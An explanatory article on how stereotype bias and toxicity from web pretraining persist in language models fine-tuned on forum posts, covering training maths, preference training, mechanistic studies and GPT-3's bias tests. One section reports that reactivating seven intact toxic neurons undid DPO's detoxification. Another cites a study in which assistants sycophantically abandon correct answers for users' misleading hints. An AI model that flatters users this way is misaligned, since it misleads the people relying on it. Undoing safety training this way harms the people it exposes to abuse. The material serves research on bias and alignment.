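# Bias and toxicity inherited from web pretraining in language models fine-tuned on forum posts

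## Background: two stages of training and two sources of bias

Developers usually train a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns from a broad collection of text, most of it from the web. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the same model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, which may be the posts of a single online forum. Either dataset can contain stereotypes and abuse, so when a forum-trained model writes something demeaning about a group of people, it may have learned this from the forum or from the web pages used in pretraining.

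### Predicting the next word

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes tokens as roughly chunks of words. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

During training the model receives real text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its millions or billions of internal numbers) so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. For a document with the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, training minimises the loss

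L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where p(xᵢ | …) is the probability that the model gave to the correct token after seeing all the earlier ones. A correct token with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss; one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Nothing in the formula rewards truth or decency. If web pages often set the name of a religion beside words about violence, a model lowers its loss by expecting those words there.

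Pretraining usually takes between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens of text, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation whose archive holds over 300 billion web pages. Most companies don't disclose exactly what data they use, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data of its Olmo models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) list 5.93 trillion tokens for the main pretraining stage. Web pages from Common Crawl make up 76.1% of these tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, computer code 6.89%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

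The Olmo team filtered the web pages in that mix heavily, starting with 252.6 billion documents and keeping 9.7 billion. They dropped spam, adult sites, garbled or repetitive text, and pages in languages other than English, and then removed duplicates. A classifier also scored each page for quality. Such filters catch junk more readily than prejudice, and a fluent, well-spelled article that stereotypes a group can pass them all.

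Such a corpus contains less forum text than one might expect, because Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and developers often filter out forums full of hate speech. But after the main stage, the Olmo team trained the model on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, and 5.9 billion of those were quiz questions that another language model had written from Reddit posts and comments. A base model, meaning the model at the end of pretraining, has usually been trained on some forum text before anyone fine-tunes it on a forum.

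A forum dataset is tiny compared with a pretraining mix. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 212 million tokens from Reddit. The Olmo 3 pretraining mix is about 28,000 times larger. Wang and colleagues chose Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter, but only 34 million of the tokens were in sentences that their classifier rated as definitely toxic. The forum text could still have more influence on the finished model than the pretraining text, because fine-tuning comes last and often every update in it moves the model towards the forum.

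### How a model meets a forum

The simplest method is continued pretraining, which trains the model on raw posts with the same next-word objective as before. Wang and colleagues took a one-billion-parameter Olmo model from shortly before the end of its pretraining and replaced about 5% of the last four billion tokens with Reddit text. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used the same method on GPT-2, with web documents instead of posts, and called it domain-adaptive pretraining. A model trained this way on forum posts learns to produce both opening posts and replies.

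A developer who wants a model that answers people is more likely to train it on pairs of posts and replies. Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, built each training example from a post's title and text, a special marker, and one comment, and cut it off at 128 tokens. After training, a user's question takes the place of the post, and the model writes the comment. Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026), in *RedditPersona*, applied a version of this method to 16 million comments from 112 Reddit communities, formatting each example as a chatbot conversation. An opening instruction names the community, the user's message contains the post and the comments leading up to the reply, and the forum member's reply stands in for the chatbot's answer.

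LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, concerns a different choice: which numbers in the model change. Ordinary fine-tuning may alter every weight. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) writes the output of one layer as

h = xW₀ᵀ + x(BA)ᵀ

where x is the layer's input and W₀ the table of pretrained weights, with n rows and d columns. The trainable part consists of two thin tables: B has n rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and the rank r is a small number that the developer chooses. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B together hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. For a whole model the saving is similar: in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), LoRA added roughly 65 million trainable weights to a model with 12 billion, or 0.55%.

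LoRA can therefore be used with either kind of training text. Ghaffari and colleagues use it with reply threads. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) uses it for continued pretraining of a small Gemma model, where it did slightly worse than full training at low ranks and matched or slightly beat it at higher ones. That test measured knowledge of news events, not bias, but it is still a reason not to assume that a small addition can have only a small effect. LoRA keeps all the pretrained weights intact, so a developer who removes the addition gets the old model back.

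### Base model or assistant

Forum training can start from a base model or from a finished assistant. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as a web page might. The developer turns the base model into an assistant through post-training. For Olmo 3, this involved example answers to imitate, then pairs of better and worse answers, then rewards for good results. Post-training is also small next to pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, under 1% of the pretraining figure.

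The starting point matters because forum training can undo some of this work. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a post-trained assistant, and used LoRA to train it on posts from Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents write the posts. As a control, they trained other copies on the same number of Reddit posts. They tested every version on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model prefers true answers to common human falsehoods. The original assistant scored 36.6%. The Reddit copies scored about 21%, regardless of how long or intensively they were trained, and the Moltbook copies scored about as low.

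Brach and colleagues also had another AI model grade the answers to a set of open questions for alignment, roughly how well they fit what a well-behaved assistant would write. These results were less clear. The original scored 93 out of 100, and the three Reddit copies scored 92.5, 75 and 87, with a margin of nearly 17 points on the lowest figure. Neither test measures bias against any group, and both rest on one model. But the drop in truthfulness is large, and nobody had picked the Reddit posts for being false or nasty. An assistant that becomes more hostile after training on forum posts may have learned the hostility from the posts or merely lost some of the effects of its post-training, whereas a base model has no post-training to lose.

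### Bias and toxicity

Stereotype bias is a systematic difference in how a model describes or treats comparable social groups. To test for it, Wald and Pfahler ask a model the same question many times, changing only the group named, and check whether the replies differ on average in sentiment or toxicity. One unpleasant sentence about Muslims is weak evidence of bias under this definition, because the model might produce equally unpleasant sentences about Christians.

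Toxicity is rude, hateful or abusive language in a single text, whoever it is aimed at. Researchers rarely read enough output to judge it by hand, so they use automatic classifiers that score each text from 0 to 1. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective API, a commercial classifier that detects rude or disrespectful comments likely to drive people out of a discussion. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. Some classifiers also separate kinds of toxicity. *Measuring Online Hate on 4chan using Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes Detoxify, a free classifier with one label for general toxicity and another for attacks on people's identity, such as their race or religion.

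A text can be biased without being toxic. Wald and Pfahler asked GPT-Neo, a base model that they had not yet fine-tuned, how asexual people earn money. One reply suggested that a physical or mental flaw might keep them from earning any. Detoxify scored this demeaning stereotype at only 0.25, and its English is calm and grammatical. A text can also be toxic without stereotyping anyone, as when one forum member tells another "shut up, you idiot, you've wired it backwards". A filter for abusive words would catch the insult but could easily miss the stereotype.

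A model can also harm people by how it treats them, even if it never writes about them. Gehman and colleagues point to research showing that toxicity classifiers overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English. A forum that let such a classifier delete posts would silence some of its members for saying who they are. Many classifiers are themselves fine-tuned language models, so the two-stage problem arises here too. Detoxify, for example, was made by further training BERT, a pretrained model from Google, on comments that people had labelled for toxicity.

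The misjudgements also affect the measurements. In Wald and Pfahler's study, every model tested had its highest average toxicity scores on prompts about homosexual people. They warn that the classifier rates the word "gay" as severely toxic by itself, so a reply that merely repeats the question can get a high score. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from the classifier rather than the model.

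### A polite forum and a hostile answer

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model on the posts and replies of a forum about model railways. The moderators keep the forum friendly, and nobody has mentioned religion there in ten years. When a tester asks the model about Muslims, it answers that they are dangerous and should be kept out of the country. Where did this answer come from?

A biased answer may come from the base model. If so, the base model would give such answers about as often as the fine-tuned one when asked the same question many times. Base models treat religions differently even before they are fine-tuned on forum posts. The 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3 reported tests for this, and in Wald and Pfahler's measurements GPT-Neo's replies averaged 0.30 for Christians and 0.17 for Muslims on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1. Both averages are mildly positive, so they show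 a gap between the groups but not outright hostility.

The bias may come from the forum. The railway forum was invented to be a harmless example, but real forums have off-topic threads, sarcasm and abusive members whom the moderators missed. A developer can search the posts for bias, or train a second copy of the model on a cleaned version of them and compare the two models. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison by training one of their models on only the Reddit sentences that a classifier had rated as harmless, to separate the effect of Reddit's general style from the effect of its abuse.

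Or the forum posts may have brought out something already in the base model. The railway posts contain no view of Muslims, but they train the model to reply as a member of an internet forum. In the pretraining web text, people who write that way also give opinions about religion, some of them vicious. If the developer started from an assistant, the railway posts may instead have weakened its tendency to refuse to insult people. In discussing limitations, Wald and Pfahler suggest a related possibility, that fine-tuning might amplify a pretraining bias that is absent from the forum data. They expect this where the bias is tied to a topic the forum does discuss, which would not cover the railway case, and they did not test it. They also cite research suggesting that the fine-tuning data may matter more for eventual harm than the pretraining data.

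This last possibility makes it hard to divide the bias between the two stages. Inherited bias here means the part of a fine-tuned model's bias that comes from pretraining and would be smaller with a different base model. Suppose the original model gives 20 hostile answers in 1,000 before the railway training and 60 after it, while a cleaner base model gives 5 both before and after. Comparing the original model before and after training suggests that the forum is responsible for 40 of the 60. Swapping in the cleaner base model removes 55 of the 60, so by that measure nearly all of the bias is inherited. Both calculations are correct, and they overlap because the extra 40 answers appear only when that base model is trained on that forum. A developer who tests only the finished model can't tell how much each stage contributed to the 60.

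## How biased associations enter the weights and why fine-tuning leaves many in place

When a developer fine-tunes a model on a forum, the weights already hold word associations from the web. The model learned them by minimizing its next-word loss, and the mathematics of that loss suggests that a modest amount of forum text will leave many of them in place. Experiments on models' internals and on forgetting mostly support this, but they also show that long or aggressive fine-tuning can badly damage what the model learned earlier.

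### Learning which words occur together

Suppose that the phrase "The mechanic said that" occurs 1,000 times in the pretraining text, followed by "he" 750 times and by "she" 250 times. If the model gives "he" the probability p and "she" the probability 1 − p, its average loss on the next word is

−[0.75 log p + 0.25 log(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the model gives "he" a probability of 0.75, which is the share of "he" in the text. A model that gave both pronouns a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and training would push its probability for "he" towards 0.75.

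Few phrases occur 1,000 times, so a model usually has to predict from looser patterns, such as which words tend to turn up near each other. Researchers measure these patterns with pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(w, g) = log [p(w, g) / (p(w) p(g))]

Here p(w, g) is the share of passages that contain both words, and p(w) p(g) is the share that would contain both if the words occurred independently. PMI is zero when the words occur together as often as they would by chance, positive when they occur together more often, and negative when they do so less often.

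If "he" occurs in 100,000 of a million short passages, "she" in 50,000 and "mechanic" in 1,000, then by chance "mechanic" should share 100 passages with "he" and 50 with "she". If the actual counts are 150 and 50, the PMI of "mechanic" with "he" is log 1.5, or about 0.41, and with "she" it is zero. "He" appears with "mechanic" three times as often as "she" does. A factor of 2 comes from "he" being more common overall, and a factor of 1.5 from its association with "mechanic". PMI measures only the association, but a model that imitates the text learns both factors.

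A high PMI does not always indicate prejudice. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) gives the example of "female" and "pregnant", which should have a high PMI. In an unbiased world, words like "successful" and "intelligent" would have a PMI of about zero with any gender.

*Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) computes these scores by counting word pairs in ten-word windows across the Pile, a large public pretraining dataset. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) compares a language model's gender bias at different stages of training with word counts and with PMI scores for 18 gendered words. It also points out that the model has access only to patterns in text, not to labour statistics. If writers mention male mechanics more often than their share of the workforce warrants, the model learns the proportion in the text.

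### What one training step changes

*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (2021) describes the last step in how a model computes word probabilities, which helps explain how forum posts affect such a pattern. The model turns the context x into a list of numbers, f(x), and holds another list, e(w), for each word w. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the word's score, z = e(w)·f(x). The word's probability is exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all words. The log-odds of "he" over "she" are therefore the difference between their scores.

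Suppose, to begin with, that fine-tuning changes only the word lists e(w). In a forum post, the model meets context x and gives each word a probability p. Let y be 1 for the word that really came next and 0 for all the others. One training step then changes each word's list by −η(p − y) f(x), where η is the step size. The word's score in a different context x′ changes as a result by

−η [f(x′)·f(x)] (p − y)

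The term in square brackets measures how similar the model's representations of the two contexts are. If the representations have nothing in common, the term is zero and the forum post has no effect on x′.

Real fine-tuning also changes the weights that compute f(x). Ren and Sutherland worked out the general case for language models in 2024, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates their result. For the output scores it comes to

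Δz(x′) ≈ −η K(x′, x) (p(x) − y)

where Δz is the change in the scores, and K compares how each weight in the network affects the two contexts. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022), which derives an earlier version, describes K as the network's notion of "similarity". The error in the approximation grows with the square of the step size. The full formula has a further factor, because it tracks log-probabilities instead of scores, but this subtracts the same amount from every word and cancels out of the odds between any two.

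In the mechanic example, the base model gives "he" odds of 3 to 1 over "she", a log-odds of 1.10. Suppose it gives the same odds in sentences about model railways, but the forum's members write "he" and "she" equally often. Training on their posts brings the odds in those contexts down to even, a log-odds shift of 1.10. If the similarity between a railway context and the mechanic sentence is 0.1, on a scale where a context's similarity to itself is 1, the mechanic sentence shifts by only 0.11. Its log-odds fall to 0.99, or odds of 2.7 to 1. With a similarity of 0.5, the odds would fall to 1.7 to 1. These figures are invented, but they show how fine-tuning on a forum's posts can remove a stereotype from the forum's own subject and leave most of it in place elsewhere.

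The size of each step also depends on the factor p − y, which is small when the model already predicts a forum post well. For a word that did not occur, y is zero, so the downward push is proportional to p. In a post about track gauges, a slur may have a probability of one in ten million, so its absence barely changes the weights. Even ten years of polite posts about trains therefore do little to make the model less likely to produce abuse.

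Adding up thousands of steps in this way assumes that K stays roughly constant. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* notes that this holds for very wide networks with very small learning rates, conditions that real fine-tuning may not meet. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland checked a weaker assumption for language models and found that one input's relative influence on another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

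Similarity also depends on more than topic. Forum replies share a tone and layout, so the model may treat a reply about trains and a reply about religion as more similar than their subjects suggest. The formula also works in the other direction. If the railway forum had favoured "he" even more strongly than the web, a little of that preference would have spread to the mechanic sentence.

### Preference training keeps the odds between equally good answers

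An assistant's post-training usually includes preference training. In the standard version, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. A model can learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model, so the developer adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training tries to maximise

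Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where both sums run over all possible answers. The starting model gives an answer the probability π₀(y|x), and the model in training gives it π(y|x). The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

The best possible solution has a simple form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, which adds a constant λ to the problem. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

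r(x, y) − β (log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for log π(y|x) gives log π₀(y|x) + r(x, y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials,

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

so the trained model is the old one with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. For two answers y₁ and y₂, the constant cancels:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π₀(y₁|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] · exp([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β)

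If both answers have the same reward, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change, whatever the value of β. "The mechanic said that he" and "The mechanic said that she" are equally polite and grammatical, so raters who judge answers on helpfulness have no reason to prefer either. A model that began with odds of 3 to 1 therefore still has those odds after fine-tuning.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) prove this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and show that it also holds if the penalty measures the divergence in the opposite direction. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. Evidence that fits two possibilities equally well can't change their relative odds.

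By the same formula, even a small difference in reward can greatly change the old odds. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β at 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the odds of the better-rewarded answer over the other are multiplied by more than 10⁴³. At the same β, a gap of about 0.001 in favour of the less likely answer is enough to turn odds of 3 to 1 into even odds. A reward model that scores a stereotype even slightly lower than the alternative could in principle wipe it out, and one that scores it slightly higher could make it nearly universal. Exact preservation of the old odds is an idealisation, because learned reward models seldom give two different answers exactly the same score and real training stops before it reaches the optimum.

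In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show that the starting model can distort the result even when the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly. When β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model, is 1, the trained model's odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the starting model's. If raters split 70 to 30 between two answers and the starting model splits 80 to 20, the trained model ends up at about 90 to 10. In tests on Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B, the starting models' preferences between pairs of answers were often close to 0 or 100%, and the penalty makes such extreme preferences hard to change. Xiao and colleagues use "bias" to mean any gap between the model's preferences and the raters', not stereotypes in particular. They suspect that many of the extreme preferences come from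 differences in length, since a longer answer has a lower probability.

This explains why an assistant may still carry its base model's associations when training on forum posts begins. It does not apply directly to the forum training itself, which usually has no such penalty.

### What changes inside the model

The formulas describe a model's output, while *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines the weights. It compares GPT-2 medium, a small model from OpenAI, before and after training to avoid toxic text. The training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected texts. DPO needs no separate reward model and uses a frozen copy of the original model as the reference.

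Each of the 24 layers in GPT-2 medium has a block of 4,096 neurons. A neuron has a key vector, which determines how strongly it responds to the model's current internal state, and a value vector, which it adds to that state in proportion to its response. This makes some next words more likely and others less likely. To find the neurons that promote abusive language, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states, using 561,808 comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They then picked the 128 value vectors whose directions were closest to the one the classifier had learned for toxicity. Several of these promoted swear words, and another promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

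DPO cut the model's average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to provoke extreme abuse, but it barely changed the weights. Every part of the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. The toxic value vectors remained, but many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the internal state so that it activated their neurons less strongly.

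If the toxic neurons were intact, it should be possible to switch them back on. Lee and colleagues took just seven of them and multiplied their key vectors by ten, so that they responded to more of the model's internal states. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. This is good evidence that DPO had bypassed the toxic neurons without removing them, at least in this one small model.

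Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models, and corrected part of the explanation. They ran each original model but replaced the responses of its 256 most toxic neurons with their average values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quieting these neurons, the replacement should have produced most of DPO's reduction in toxicity. It produced only 24% of that reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

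In all four models, DPO shifted the activity of neurons throughout the network. Slightly more than half of the neurons contributed less to toxicity afterwards and the rest contributed more, with a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues copied over the changes in all the neurons that contributed less, toxicity fell below DPO's level in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close to it in the other two models.

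So Lee and colleagues' account of how the bypass works was wrong, or at least incomplete. But Yang and colleagues also found that the value vectors had hardly changed, again with a cosine similarity of 0.99, so the correction doesn't undermine the more important claim. The reactivation test is harder to generalise. If a few toxic neurons explain so little of the effect in newer models, reactivating seven of them may not be enough to undo those models' training.

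Both studies concern toxicity, and a model may store an association between mechanics and men differently from a swear word. Both also concern DPO, and Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's built-in pull towards the original model keeps the changes small and spread out. They contrast their result with earlier work on synthetic tasks, in which ordinary fine-tuning made larger, more localised changes in the late layers, like a wrapper around what the model had already learned. A wrapper would also leave the pretrained associations in place, but results from synthetic tasks are weak evidence of what fine-tuning on forum posts does.

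### Drift back towards pretraining

If pretrained behaviour survives later training, further training might bring it out again. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are elastic, meaning that they tend to keep the behaviour they learned in pretraining and return to it quickly when something disturbs their post-training.

Ji and colleagues treat a model as a compression program, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. A model with limited capacity does best overall by favouring the larger of two datasets. They show that adding a small third dataset worsens the model's fit to each of the earlier two at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 100 times larger than the post-training data, the fit to the post-training data worsens roughly 100 times as fast. The proof relies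 on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which they list as its main limitation. It also treats the model as fitted to all three datasets together, whereas in practice the final updates come from the last dataset alone.

The experiments test two predictions. For the first, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved each model at three points during fine-tuning. They then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones, and earlier versions on answers from later ones. The first gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the closest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. This fits a tendency to return towards the pretrained state, but the earlier versions' answers may have been easier to predict.

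To test the second prediction, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but they got worse faster and ended up less safe than those with less. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the models returning close to their pretrained behaviour. The pattern was the same with positive and negative film reviews. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in versions of TinyLlama, a small model, that had seen more pretraining text.

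The second batch of data in this test itself contained unsafe answers, so the model may have become unsafe by learning from them, without any influence from pretraining. Training on posts from a polite forum would be a cleaner test, because they contain little abuse to learn from. The closest result so far is the drop in truthfulness that Brach and colleagues found after training on ordinary Reddit posts, but mistakes in those posts could also have caused it.

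### How much fine-tuning can overwrite

But there is also a good deal of evidence that fine-tuning can badly damage what a model learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, measured this effect in Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta. They trained copies on code or mathematics, using either full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, or LoRA. They then tested each copy on common sense and school science, which the new data did not cover. The table gives average accuracy on these tests after long training, so a lower figure means more forgetting.

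| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Programming questions and answers | 41.4% | 50.9% |
| Raw web pages about mathematics | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 55.9% | 56.7% |

LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning on code and only slightly less on mathematics, but it also learned less. After 20 billion tokens of raw code, the best LoRA version solved 22.4% of a set of programming problems, against 26.3% for full fine-tuning. Forgetting generally got worse with longer training.

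The third row suggests that training on forum posts may leave much of the base model's knowledge in place, along with its prejudices. The mathematical web pages in that row caused the least forgetting, and Biderman and colleagues note that they consist largely of English sentences. Forum posts are also mostly ordinary English from the web. But even a small dataset can cause a lot of forgetting if the model trains on it repeatedly. The programming questions and answers came to only 73 million tokens, about a third of the Reddit text that Wang and colleagues used, yet up to 16 passes over them caused more forgetting than 20 billion tokens of raw code. A developer who makes many passes over a set of forum replies could overwrite quite a lot of what the base model learned.

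*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning even when both fit the new task equally well. In a test on RoBERTa, a small language model, however, LoRA forgot more at large learning rates. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also reports a substantial drop in earlier abilities under ordinary LoRA. Penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for those abilities reduced the drop by roughly four percentage points. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) found signs in a simplified mathematical model that forgetting begins once the added weights or the network's depth pass a threshold. Freezing the original weights does not prevent this, because the finished model also uses the added ones.

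These experiments measured skills and knowledge, not stereotypes. A model can get worse at science questions and still associate mechanics with men, because that association may be simpler or more widely reinforced in the pretraining text. It could also lose the association without getting worse at science questions.

In *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023) trained models to give stereotyped answers to questions that did not contain enough information to answer, such as which of two people did something wrong. The right answer was "unknown". Models that had earlier learned to answer safely became much more biased, and larger ones did so faster. A further round of training on safe answers quickly reversed the change. Fine-tuning can therefore greatly change a behaviour in either direction when the training examples deal with that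 same behaviour, as the update formula predicts when the similarity between contexts is close to 1.

The same experiments show two limits of such corrections. In the larger models, safe training made the unsafe examples fade faster than harmless ones only when the safe and unsafe examples dealt with the same kind of harm. And when Zhao and colleagues alternated between safe and unsafe data, the models immediately recalled unsafe material that had seemed to fade. Good behaviour after safe training was therefore poor evidence that the biased answers had left the weights.

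Some biases do not come from pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how often five base models and the assistants built from them dropped a correct multiple-choice answer for one suggested by a misleading hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. The Llama assistant did so about 5,950 times and its base model 11 times. In three other families, the base models did so at under 4% of the assistants' rate. Qwen's base model did so more often than its assistant, possibly because its developers had used earlier assistants to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, though the study could not test this. Following a misleading hint is different from stereotyping a group, but the comparison shows why finding a bias in an assistant is not enough to conclude that it came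 from web text.

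## What the GPT-3 paper measured, and how far its figures carry

Researchers have to test a model before it is fine-tuned to find out what it learned from the web alone. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3, reports the best-known tests of this kind. GPT-3 linked most jobs with men, Black people with negative words, and Islam with terrorism. These results are a good reason to check any model pretrained on similar text for the same biases. But they don't show how biased a model will be after training on a forum, and they describe a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn.

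### The model and its training text

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, with between 125 million and 13 billion weights. They trained each model on 300 billion tokens of text from five sources.

| Source | Share of training mix | Tokens available | Passes during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
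| WebText2 (linked web pages) | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Brown and colleagues sampled more heavily from sources they considered better, so GPT-3's training covered Wikipedia more than three times but less than half of the Common Crawl text. They had already cut Common Crawl from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, mainly by keeping pages that resembled a set of high-quality reference texts.

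The tastes of forum users influenced GPT-3's pretraining through the second source, WebText2. This is an enlarged version of WebText, the GPT-2 dataset that OpenAI built from pages Reddit users had linked to. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) note in *The Pile* that WebText used Reddit votes as a sign of a page's quality. Vanian (2020) reported in *Your favorite A.I. language tool is toxic* that GPT-2's training data included articles shared on r/The_Donald, a community that Reddit banned for breaking its hate speech rules.

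According to OpenAI's list of retired products, *Deprecations*, the company shut down the original GPT-3, sold as davinci, on 4 January 2024, along with the versions that customers had fine-tuned through the old service. The recommended replacement, davinci-002, had a shutdown date of 28 September 2026. OpenAI's current models belong to the GPT-6 line, and the company no longer publishes a training mix like the one above. The training data section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions only "diverse datasets" and a filtering process.

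### Jobs and gender

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared how probable it was that the next word would indicate a man, such as "man" or "male", or a woman. The male words were more probable for 83% of the occupations. Jobs that require a lot of education, such as legislator and banker, leaned heavily male, as did hard physical jobs, such as mason and millwright. Midwife, nurse, receptionist and housekeeper leaned female.

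To summarise the results in one number, Brown and colleagues calculated

average bias = (1/n) Σ log [P(female | context) / P(male | context)]

where n is the number of occupations, the context is the opening given to the model, and the sum runs over all the occupations. A score of zero means even odds on average, and a negative score means a male lean. They repeated the test with "competent" or "incompetent" before the occupation. The last column of the table converts each average to odds by undoing the logarithm, on the usual convention that it is a natural one: for the first row, e to the power of 1.11 is about 3.

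| Opening | Average bias | Odds of a female word to a male one |
|---|---|---|
| "The detective was a" | −1.11 | 1 to 3.0 |
| "The competent detective was a" | −2.14 | 1 to 8.5 |
| "The incompetent detective was a" | −1.15 | 1 to 3.2 |

An average of logarithms can hide a lot of variation. If one job had even odds and another had odds of 1 to 9, the average of their logarithms would be −1.10, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 3. The ratio also doesn't measure how often the model mentions gender. If GPT-3 usually continues "The detective was a" with something like "former soldier", the test compares two unlikely continuations.

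Some of the male lean may have nothing to do with work, because male words may be more common overall, as with the mechanic. An opening with no occupation in it, such as "The visitor was a", would help to check this, but the paper gives no such comparison. Adding "competent" multiplied the odds in favour of men by about 2.8, which is harder to explain by the general frequency of male words because that frequency is the same with and without the adjective. Adding "incompetent" hardly changed the odds, although it should have moved them towards women if GPT-3 had also associated incompetence with women.

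A second test used Winogender, a set of sentences in which the model must identify whom a pronoun refers to. In one example, an advisor meets an advisee "because she wanted to get advice about job applications", and "she" could be either person. The largest GPT-3 model got 64.17% right overall, the highest score of the eight models. On sentences where the pronoun referred to the person named by occupation, it got 81.7% right with female pronouns and 76.7% with male ones. The 13-billion-weight model scored 60% on these sentences for both, and all the smaller models did better with male pronouns. Brown and colleagues saw this as preliminary evidence that larger models are less prone to errors caused by bias.

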